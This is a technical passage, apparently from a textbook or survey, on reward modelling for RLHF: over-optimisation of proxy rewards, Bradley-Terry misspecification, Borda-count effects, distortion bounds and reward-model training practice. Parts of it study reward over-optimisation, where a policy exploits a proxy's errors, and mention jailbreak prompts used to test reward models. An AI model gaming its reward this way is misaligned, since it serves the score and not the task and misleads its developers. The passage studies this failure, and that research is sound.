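Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's fitted reward keeps rising while its true reward stops rising or falls. Measuring it requires many judgements of true quality, so researchers often use a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy model, and later evaluates the policy. Gao and colleagues established this design in 2022. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the gold reward rose, peaked and then declined while the proxy reward kept increasing. The curve's shape depended on whether they used reinforcement learning or another search method. Zhu and colleagues cite the decline as an observed failure of maximum likelihood.

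Gao and colleagues found no clear rule in their experiments for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The expected gain of any policy is then at most

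σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K limits the gain because a policy that stays close to the reference cannot concentrate on very rare, very good responses. M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew the rewards of these relevant responses could gain only about as much as the largest of 2pM normal draws. For p = 0.01, increasing the data from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises this limit from 3.3σ to 4.5σ. The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, including pessimism.

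This ceiling means that the gain levels off as K grows, but it need not fall. Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of the same order is achievable even for arbitrarily large K when annotators compare every pair from a list of about √(2M) responses. Each response on the list then appears in many comparisons, unlike C in the opening example. For ordinary datasets, they recommend letting K grow with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes information and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

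They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A reference model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which they split into 300 separate pairs per prompt, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The result held for noisy labels and for two ways of optimising the policy. However, √log M rises by only 35% between 1,000 and 300,000 comparisons, so other slowly growing curves might fit about as well.

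Optimising an imperfect proxy can affect the true reward in several ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among responses at the time of use. Depending on the conditions, the true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy overrates the responses that optimisation selects. In the opening example, underrating C by 7 units would have been as large an error as overrating it, but would have done no harm.

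*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and when a reward model selects among responses at the time of use. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing gains. Better coverage may be part of the reason it helps, because new comparisons can include responses that the current policy has come to favour. If they had compared C with A, annotators would have preferred A 88% of the time, and retraining would soon have corrected the mistake.

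Incomplete coverage may not explain all of the decline in experiments with a gold model. A proxy with 0.6 billion parameters may be unable to represent the rewards of a gold model more than 100 times its size, in which case the policy could exploit the proxy's errors even if coverage were complete. The gold model is also only a substitute for human judgement, so a policy can score well on it and still give responses that people dislike.

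## When human choices do not follow the model

The accuracy guarantees assume realizability, meaning that some reward function in the class reproduces people's choice probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula. The model is misspecified if the class is too narrow to contain such a function or if no such function exists. Even then, we can work out what the maximum-likelihood fit approaches as the data grow.

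### The closest fit

For each pair of responses, let w be the share of comparisons that annotators spend on it, p the true probability that the first response wins, and z the gap that a candidate reward function gives it. As comparisons accumulate, the average log-likelihood of the candidate tends to

Σ w · [p · log s(z) + (1 − p) · log s(−z)] = −Σ w · H(p) − Σ w · KL(p ‖ s(z)),

where the sums run over pairs. The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the choice is and does not depend on the candidate. The divergence KL(p ‖ s(z)) is zero when the predicted win rate is right and positive otherwise. The maximiser therefore approaches the function in the class whose win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

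More data and better optimisation bring the fit closer to this target but do not change it. In the earlier example, a limit of 5 shrank two true gaps from 3 to 2.5 each, and 2.5 was the exact answer with unlimited data.

### A cycle, and the mix of pairs

Suppose annotators prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three. No reward function can reproduce this, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if annotators were indifferent. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, whereas predicting the true win rates would give 0.637.

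The result changes if annotators compare some pairs more often than others, even if their preferences stay the same. If only one comparison in ten is between A and C and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the fit places A 0.37 above B and B 0.37 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 68% of the time, although C actually wins 67% of the time. B would rank first if A and B were the rare pair instead, and C would rank first if B and C were.

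Annotators' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of all annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

### A population that disagrees

Disagreement between people does not by itself contradict the Bradley-Terry model. The model's formula can be derived by assuming that judgements are noisy, and Sun and colleagues show that this noise can also represent the personal biases of annotators who each choose deterministically. The derivation fails when the biases do not have the required distribution, for example when a large group has a mild preference and a smaller group has a strong one.

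Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 3 units of reward and 40% prefer B by 8, and each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with their own rewards. A then wins 57.2% of comparisons (0.6 · s(3) + 0.4 · s(−8)), so the maximum-likelihood reward gap is log(0.572/0.428), or 0.29 in favour of A. But the average reward is 1.4 higher for B (0.4 · 8 − 0.6 · 3). With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, training on the fitted gap makes A about 18 times as likely as B.

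The training loss does not reveal this, because the fitted model predicts the population's win rate exactly. At a gap of 8, the choices contain hardly any information about the strength of the minority's preference. If that preference were only 4 units, the fitted gap would be 0.32 instead of 0.29, but the average reward would favour A by 0.2.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they were following. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students.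 The fitted model assigns a low reward to information about the grants, although a minority of students depend on that information.

Their main theorem is that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the other responses. They assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a class that contains every possible reward function. They also add a small penalty on the size of the rewards to guarantee that a maximiser exists, but the result does not depend on it. At the maximum, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual one, averaged over opponents. All responses face the same opponents, so the predicted average increases with the response's own reward, and the order of the rewards matches the order of the average win rates.

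The Borda count can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses according to their ranking. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. The average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C, so B comes first. The fitted reward of B is 0.31 above that of A, although most people prefer A. If annotators had compared only A and B, the fitted reward of A would have been 0.41 above that of B.

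This also creates an incentive to lie. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, putting A first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this weakness of the Borda count is well known in voting theory.

They also prove that the fitted order agrees with the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses, apart from some unusual distributions. But the two orders can differ even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. No deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

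Their experiment used a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, one trained on the harmlessness labels for 4%, and one trained on both for 25%. They also trained a model that fits a distribution of scores to each response. Judging each response by a very low percentile of its distribution reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low percentile, since the same model's rate was 32% without it.

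*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also fits a distribution over ratings for each response, and reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models. A distribution with two peaks could represent two groups of annotators who disagree. But both methods treat the scores of two responses as independent, so they cannot represent a group that likes A because it dislikes B. Independent scores can produce a cycle, but the weakest of its three win rates is at most 61.8%, so they could not fit the two-thirds cycle exactly.

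### How much average utility the fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible damage in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with reward gaps equal to R times the differences in utility, so R is the largest reward gap anyone can have. The analysis covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses, and the main bounds are for unlimited data.

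The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (R/2) · (1 + e^−R)/(1 − e^−R),

which is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and R. It is close to R/2 when R is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, if each person makes one comparison | At least D, with many responses | At least D, with many responses |
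| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about R for large R | Can grow exponentially with R |

Nash learning needs no reward function. It chooses the policy that does best against whichever permitted rival beats it most often. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, R is about 4.6, D is 2.34 and D² is 5.5.

An example with R = 5 shows why no method can avoid a distortion of D. Suppose 4.8% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value a at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The few strong preferences for response a offset the many weak ones against it, so every response beats every other half the time. The average utility of a is 2.5 times that of the alternatives, but the data can't distinguish a from the other responses. If each person makes several comparisons, a method could use the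 patterns within one person's answers. The lower bound then applies only to methods that meet a further condition, as RLHF and Nash learning do.

The exponential result for RLHF depends on the mix of pairs. With R = 5, suppose 97% of people value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Then b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, but a beats b 71% of the time. If annotators see c about 150 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c largely determine the fitted rewards, and b gets a higher reward than a. Suppose also that the reference policy produces a and b equally often and almost never produces c. A moderate KL limit then lets the policy move nearly all its probability to b but very little to c. The 97% would be better off with a, whose average utility across everyone is 6.5 times that of b.

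Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair need not be sampled independently. They warn that this may affect public chatbot leaderboards, which fit the same likelihood and compare new and highly ranked models more often than others. They leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy, a condition that would rule out the example with c.

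A large ratio can also correspond to a small loss. In the first example, the average utilities are 0.048 and 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 0.5 to every utility would leave all the choices unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.5 to 1.06.

### Why the average is itself contested

Distortion treats average utility as the standard, but averaging different people's rewards requires a common unit. Choices reveal a reward gap only through the odds of choosing one response over the other. A gap of 8 might mean that someone cares a great deal, or just that they read carefully and rarely make mistakes. No number of comparisons can settle how to convert one person's units into another's. If the 40% who prefer B in the earlier example are just more consistent, and their units should count for half as much, the average favours A by 0.2 instead of B by 1.4.

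Even with a common unit, a high average can hide large losses for some people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient. Some methods separate annotators into groups and maximise the reward of the worst-off group. If we measure each group's loss relative to its preferred response, this rule would choose B 73% of the time and A 27% in the 60–40 example, and both groups would lose 2.2 units on average. The ordinary fit ranks A higher, while the plain average ranks B higher, so choosing between these rules is partly an ethical decision.

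### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) defend a more modest aim for reward models in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on Bradley-Terry models. They argue that selecting good responses does not require accurate win probabilities. The fitted reward r̂ only needs to be order-consistent with the true reward r, which means that for any two prompt-response pairs,

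(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0.

If a system generates 500 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep the same response under any order-consistent reward as under the true reward.

The Borda result supports this defence when people share a true reward but do not follow the logistic formula. If the probability of choosing the better response rises with the reward gap in some other way, a response with a higher true reward still has a higher average win rate. Under the assumptions of the Borda theorem, the Bradley-Terry fit still ranks the responses correctly, although it estimates the wrong reward gaps between them.

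The order alone is not enough for training with a KL penalty, because the resulting policy depends on the size of the gaps. It is also not enough when the outcome of a decision is uncertain. Suppose A is 1 unit better than B, and the choice is between B for certain and a gamble that gives A 60% of the time and C otherwise. B is the better choice if it is 2 units better than C, but the gamble is better if B is only 1.4 units better than C. Wang, Liu and Jin prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) that comparisons may not determine the best policy when the function that converts gaps into probabilities is unknown, even if it must be one of two candidates.

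Sun and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley-Terry fit with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The predicted log-odds serve as the reward. The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a typical opponent, which is again the Borda count. In the example where 60% of people rank A, B and C one way and 40% rank them another, a classifier with unlimited data would also put B first.

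Their theorem links agreement with the labels to agreement with the true order. It assumes that annotators are right at least half the time at every gap, and more often at larger gaps. It also requires the learned order to match more than 85% of the labels. The InstructGPT labels were probably too noisy for that, because the annotators' agreement rate suggests that even the true order would match at most about 84% of them.

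In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry fit and lost less performance as labels became noisier, but the Bradley-Terry fit did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The experiments covered more than 12,000 configurations, with six language models and two datasets, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with simulated error rates between 5% and 38%. Sun and colleagues used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 responses and scored the choice with the original reward model.

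The simulated annotators chose with probabilities given by the logistic function of a scaled reward gap, so the Bradley-Terry assumption was true. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how well they learn from limited data. The experiments did not include cyclic preferences or groups of annotators with different preferences.

### Preference models without a reward function

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) drop the reward function in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They fit a function P(x, y, y') that takes a prompt x and two responses and returns the probability that y wins. The only restriction is that P(x, y, y') and P(x, y', y) add up to 1, so the function can represent cyclic preferences exactly. They still choose it by maximum likelihood from a class that they assume contains the true preference function. The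 estimation oracle and the realizability assumption therefore remain, but the set of candidates is larger.

Without rewards there is no best response in the usual sense, so the goal is to find a Nash policy. Two policies compete to produce the preferred response, each with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At equilibrium both are the same policy, and no rival can do better than even against it once the penalties are counted. In the two-thirds cycle with a weak penalty, this policy chooses A, B and C about equally often. Equal fitted rewards would leave the policy the same as the reference. If the reference chose A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a rival that always chose C would beat it 62% of the time.

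However, a Nash policy does not solve the problem of unequal preference strength. With the 60–40 population and a weak penalty, it almost always chooses A, because A wins 57% of comparisons.

For a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues apply pessimism to preference functions, judging each policy by its worst result over all rivals and all functions close to the maximum-likelihood fit on the recorded pairs. The shortfall from the Nash value is at most

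4 · √(2C · log(N/δ)/n),

where N is the number of candidate functions and C is a coverage coefficient. The slope factor is absent because the argument never converts win probabilities into rewards. With C = 1, log(N/δ) = 20 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.25. The set of functions appears to be too small by the same factor of 2 that Wu and colleagues lost, and correcting it would raise the bound to 0.36.

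The coverage coefficient is likely to be far above 1, because the data must cover the Nash policy against every possible rival. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Gemma models with seven billion and two billion parameters. They concluded that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough and recommend collecting new comparisons during training.

They also compared the two kinds of model on a benchmark of preference judgements, after training both on the same data from the same starting model. The general preference model raised accuracy on reasoning questions from 74.2% to 80.7% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 87.8% to 94.8% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On chat and safety questions, the differences were less than 2 percentage points. The gains on reasoning may have arisen because having both solutions as input makes it easier to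 detect where one of them goes wrong, so they do not establish that the annotators' preferences were cyclic.

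## What training a neural reward model computes

A training run returns the function the network computes when its developers stop training. They usually stop well before the likelihood on the training data has stopped rising, so this function is usually not the most likely reward function in the class, the one an estimation oracle would return.

### A documented run

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a typical run. The developers start from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and add a linear layer that turns its last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it would normally predict the next word, into a score. Each step computes the average Bradley-Terry loss over a batch of 256 comparisons. AdamW, a variant of Adam, then adjusts the weights with a learning rate of 2 × 10^−6. The developers train for one pass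 over the data because this gave better results than the longer schedules they tried.

Other recent runs follow the same pattern with different settings. *CRISP* (2026) trains two small models for two passes and keeps the final checkpoint. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) also stops after two passes, citing the risk of "brittle reward patterns". *OR Else* (2026) freezes the language model and uses 8,000 comparisons to train only a small network on top, with about a million weights.

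| Run | What training changes | Comparisons per step | Learning rate | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 72-billion-parameter model and linear layer | 256 | 2 × 10^−6 | 1 |
| *CRISP* | 4-billion-parameter model and linear layer | 32 | 1 × 10^−5 | 2 |
| *OR Else* | Small network on a frozen model | 8 | 2 × 10^−4 | 3 |

Nothing in these runs limits the size of the score. So if the network can rank every training pair correctly, the likelihood has no maximiser in its class, and the oracle would have nothing to return.

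The learning rate limits how far training can move the weights. Adam normally changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. At a batch size of 256, one pass through 256,000 comparisons takes 1,000 steps, so a learning rate of 2 × 10^−6 moves no weight by more than about 0.002. Billions of such changes can add up to a large change in the score, but the run can only reach networks whose weights are close to those of the starting model. The oracle searches the whole class and doesn't depend on a starting point.

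### What the training loss measures

In the first pass over the data, the program computes the loss on each batch before the network has trained on it. If the comparisons are independent, the reported loss therefore estimates the loss on new data. From the second pass on, it partly measures how well the network remembers the labels, so a sudden fall at the start of the second pass may be due to memorisation.

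Lowering the training loss can make the predictions worse. In the earlier example, every response appears in only one comparison, the class can score each response freely, and every true gap is 1. Starting from equal scores, gradient descent widens every gap at the same rate in favour of the recorded winner, which is the worse response 27% of the time.

| Size of the fitted gaps | Training loss | Loss on new labels for the same pairs |
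|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.97 |

The best place to stop is at a gap of 0.43. The training loss there is about 0.49 higher than that of the best fit with gaps up to 5. The fit still meets the accuracy proof's condition that its likelihood be at least as high as that of the true reward, whose average loss here is 0.58. Stopping early can therefore leave the training loss far above its minimum without breaking that step of the proof. The bound is uninformative in this example because the class is too rich.

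The fit ranks 73% of pairs correctly at every stage after the start. A developer who monitored only accuracy would see no reason to stop at a gap of 0.43 instead of 5, although the larger gap would affect a policy very differently.

### How many passes

In a ranking of nine responses, each response belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass over shuffled pairs can train the network on the same response in eight separate steps. This helps explain why the InstructGPT team's reward model overfit within one pass.

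Many developers have since treated one pass as a rule. *RLBFF* (2025) follows it, saying that Bradley-Terry models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch" (one pass) and citing earlier work. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in *RewardBench 2*, as part of a study of 120 Bradley-Terry reward models they trained. On most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, trained on about 270,000 comparisons. It is ordered by the learning rate multiplied by the number of passes, which roughly measures how far the weights can move in total.

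| Learning rate (× 10^−6) | Passes | Product | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 57.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 55.6 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 52.9 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 49.8 |

The score peaks when the product of the learning rate and the number of passes is 6, then falls. Three passes at the lowest rate give the same score as one pass at three times that rate. Limiting only the number of passes is a poor stopping rule because one pass at the highest rate scores worse than any run at the two lower rates.

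A second pass at the middle learning rate added only 1.1 points with a different dataset and 0.3 points with a different starting model, and a third pass never improved on the second. Differences of about a point may be due to chance, since two of the reward models that Malik and colleagues list with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1.

### Failing to optimise and choosing not to

The run in the first row of the table needed more optimisation, and the run in the last row needed less. Both probably ended with the likelihood below its maximum.

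To find out which applies, a developer can continue the run and compute the loss on comparisons kept out of training. If this held-out loss falls along with the training loss, stopping earlier had made the model less accurate. If it rises while the training loss falls, stopping earlier had regularised the fit. When a later checkpoint's training loss is lower by 0.3, the optimisation gap at the earlier one was at least 0.3, but this gives no upper limit on the gap.

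In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use a different stopping rule while preparing their dataset. They train a reward model to increase the likelihood of labels from language models, but keep the checkpoint that agrees most often with a separate set of labels that people have verified. This choice depends on how the checkpoint orders the responses and ignores the size of the gaps between their rewards.

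The error bound of Sun and colleagues for neural rewards assumes that the optimisation gap shrinks as the dataset grows, but a developer who stops training early on purpose has no reason to make it shrink. Their theorem is also limited to networks that take fixed embeddings as input. *OR Else* meets this condition by using a frozen model, but most developers train the whole language model, so the embeddings change during training.

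### When nothing limits the size of the reward

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied where large rewards come from inside the network. With a linear last layer, the reward is

r(x, y) = ‖w‖ · ‖h(x, y)‖ · cos ψ,

where w is the list of weights in that layer, h(x, y) is the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them. They found that ‖w‖ stayed close to its initial value of 1, while the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved steadily apart and the size of the difference varied more and more from pair to pair. They argue that this growing spread makes reward models unreliable on unfamiliar text.

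The constant length of w may be due more to the learning rate than to the loss. One of their three-billion-parameter models was trained for 400 steps per pass at a peak learning rate of 3 × 10^−6. If the optimiser was a variant of Adam, as is usual, no weight could move by more than about 0.0006, so the length of w, a vector of 2,048 weights, could change by at most about 0.03.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds

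λ · (average reward of all responses in the batch)²

to the loss, with λ = 0.001 in the main experiments. They say that it holds back extreme rewards, and the gradient they print is proportional to each response's own reward. But differentiating the penalty gives a gradient proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every response. BSR is therefore a centring penalty, and like the one discussed earlier it allows gaps of any size if the rewards balance around zero. Because batches are random, it also slightly discourages differences in average reward between pairs, but with 128 comparisons per batch the weight on the variance of those averages is only λ/128, or about 0.000008.

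The measurements are more persuasive than this explanation. Hong and colleagues labelled 51,200 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and trained four language models on them with four random seeds each. They compared BSR with the plain loss and three alternatives. A hinge loss gives no incentive to widen a gap beyond a fixed margin, a normalised loss divides each gap by the size of the two rewards, and a "boosted" loss separately pushes the rewards of preferred responses above zero and those of rejected responses below it. The table shows agreement with ArmoRM on new prompts answered by language models that did not contribute to the training data. The measure is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

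| Loss | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Normalised | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| Boosted | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| BSR | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |

BSR did best with every model, but by small margins. Its largest gain in τ, 0.024 for the bigger Qwen model, means that it ordered about 1.2% more of the pairs correctly. Changing the source of the responses had a larger effect. With the plain loss, the same model's τ fell from 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar language models to 0.587 when the language models were new too, which means that it ordered 5.9% fewer of the pairs correctly. The boosted loss did poorly, which fits the view that pushing rewards outwards is harmful. The normalised loss did even worse, so removing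 size from the fit altogether doesn't help either.

Hong and colleagues also trained eight-billion-parameter reward models with three values of λ and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark with easy, normal and hard pairs. As λ rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.9% to 55.7% and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. The comparison with the plain loss is less informative because the plain model was another team's released checkpoint, not a rerun with matching settings.

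The choice of reward model also affected the policies. In an experiment with a small Qwen policy, ArmoRM's scores stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the BSR model. In another experiment, with the eight-billion-parameter reward models, the BSR policy wrote responses 39% shorter than the plain policy's. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the plain policy. The paper reports this 0.6-point difference as a 7% gain, which is the relative increase.

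A penalty can also target particular differences in reward. *reWordBench* (2025) penalises a reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The likelihood contains no information about such differences unless annotators compare paraphrases, so the penalty adds the assumption that a response and its paraphrase deserve similar rewards. Standard reward models lose accuracy on reworded benchmark texts, and the penalty cut this loss by roughly half on a difficult set of chat questions. It also helped with changes very different from paraphrasing, but not with safety questions, perhaps because the training data had no examples aimed at safety. In policy training, a language-model judge preferred the results obtained with the penalised reward model to those obtained with a standard one in up to 59% of cases.

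Changing the loss has not reliably improved benchmark scores. In *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the model trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss scored 93.8 on the original RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, and beat those trained with the other losses tried. Liu and colleagues later compared reward models derived from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The one trained with the plain loss had the highest average over seven benchmarks, but only narrowly, at 71.2 against 71.0 for the closest variant.

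Better data made a larger difference. Liu and colleagues trained models with the plain loss on 26 million carefully selected comparisons, and their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9.

### Whether held-out accuracy predicts a good policy

That small model scores 9 points below the 27-billion-parameter one on the original RewardBench but averages about 1 point higher on the other six benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after policy training.

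Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict downstream performance better, and tested this in two ways. In the first, each of 113 reward models picked the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks. The average quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The responses also came from a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones answered correctly too often for the choice to matter.

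The second test used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which scored 54.1 on a set of nine tasks.

| Reward models | Score on RewardBench 2 | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three with deliberately reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, with different training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
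| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Among the nine models in the first row, the benchmark score is not a useful predictor of how well the policy performs. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. The overtrained model from the last row of the earlier table scored 49.8 and produced a policy that scored 60.2. These results may understate the harm from a bad reward, since Malik and colleagues report each policy's best checkpoint, which hides any later decline.

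The reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest scores on RewardBench 2 but barely improved the policy. Coverage alone cannot explain this, because one of them used the same comparisons as several of the successful Tulu models, and those comparisons include responses from the policy's own starting model. It differed from those Tulu models in its starting language model, although Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same base model. A guarantee for the estimation oracle cannot account for this effect, because the maximum of the likelihood is defined without reference to where training starts.

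Selecting the best of 16 responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them, which accuracy measures. PPO also depends on the size of the reward gaps, and it changes the responses that the reward model scores.

### Which assumptions a developer can check

Held-out loss depends on the size of the reward gap in each pair, as well as on which item scores higher. Its expected value exceeds the loss of the true choice probabilities by the average KL divergence between the true and predicted win rates. This divergence is at least twice the squared error in the win rate, so a small excess means the predictions are accurate on average for pairs from the held-out distribution. The argument does not require an oracle, a bounded reward or realizability, and it applies to any network, however it was trained.

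The loss of the true probabilities is unknown, but if annotators err independently, it is at least 0.38, the earlier floor based on how often the InstructGPT annotators disagreed. A reward model with a held-out loss of 0.45 on such pairs would then have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.19 in its win probabilities, apart from sampling error. The same loss on the training data gave a weaker limit of 0.27, and that calculation required realizability and a small class.

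If a reward model is calibrated, the response it favours wins about 80% of the held-out pairs for which it predicts an 80% win rate. If that response wins only 65%, the gaps between rewards are too large, and dividing all the rewards by a constant chosen on held-out data may correct them. In the memorisation example, dividing the gaps of 5 by 11.5 gives the same fit as stopping at 0.43. Real networks do not widen every gap equally, so rescaling and early stopping will usually give different results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls Bradley-Terry scores uncalibrated in another sense, because they give no absolute measure of quality, though their win probabilities can still be correct.

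Held-out loss may be poor because the class lacks the true reward, because the optimiser missed a better function in the class, or because the dataset is too small to identify that function. The loss alone does not show which assumption failed. Training a larger network or collecting more comparisons can suggest an answer, but neither proves that the optimiser found the global maximum or that the class contains the true reward. Repeated labels can refute the Bradley-Terry model, for example by revealing a cycle of preferences.

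These checks apply only to the pairs in the held-out set. Policy training produces new responses, so a developer who wants the same assurance for these responses has to collect comparisons of them and compute the loss again.
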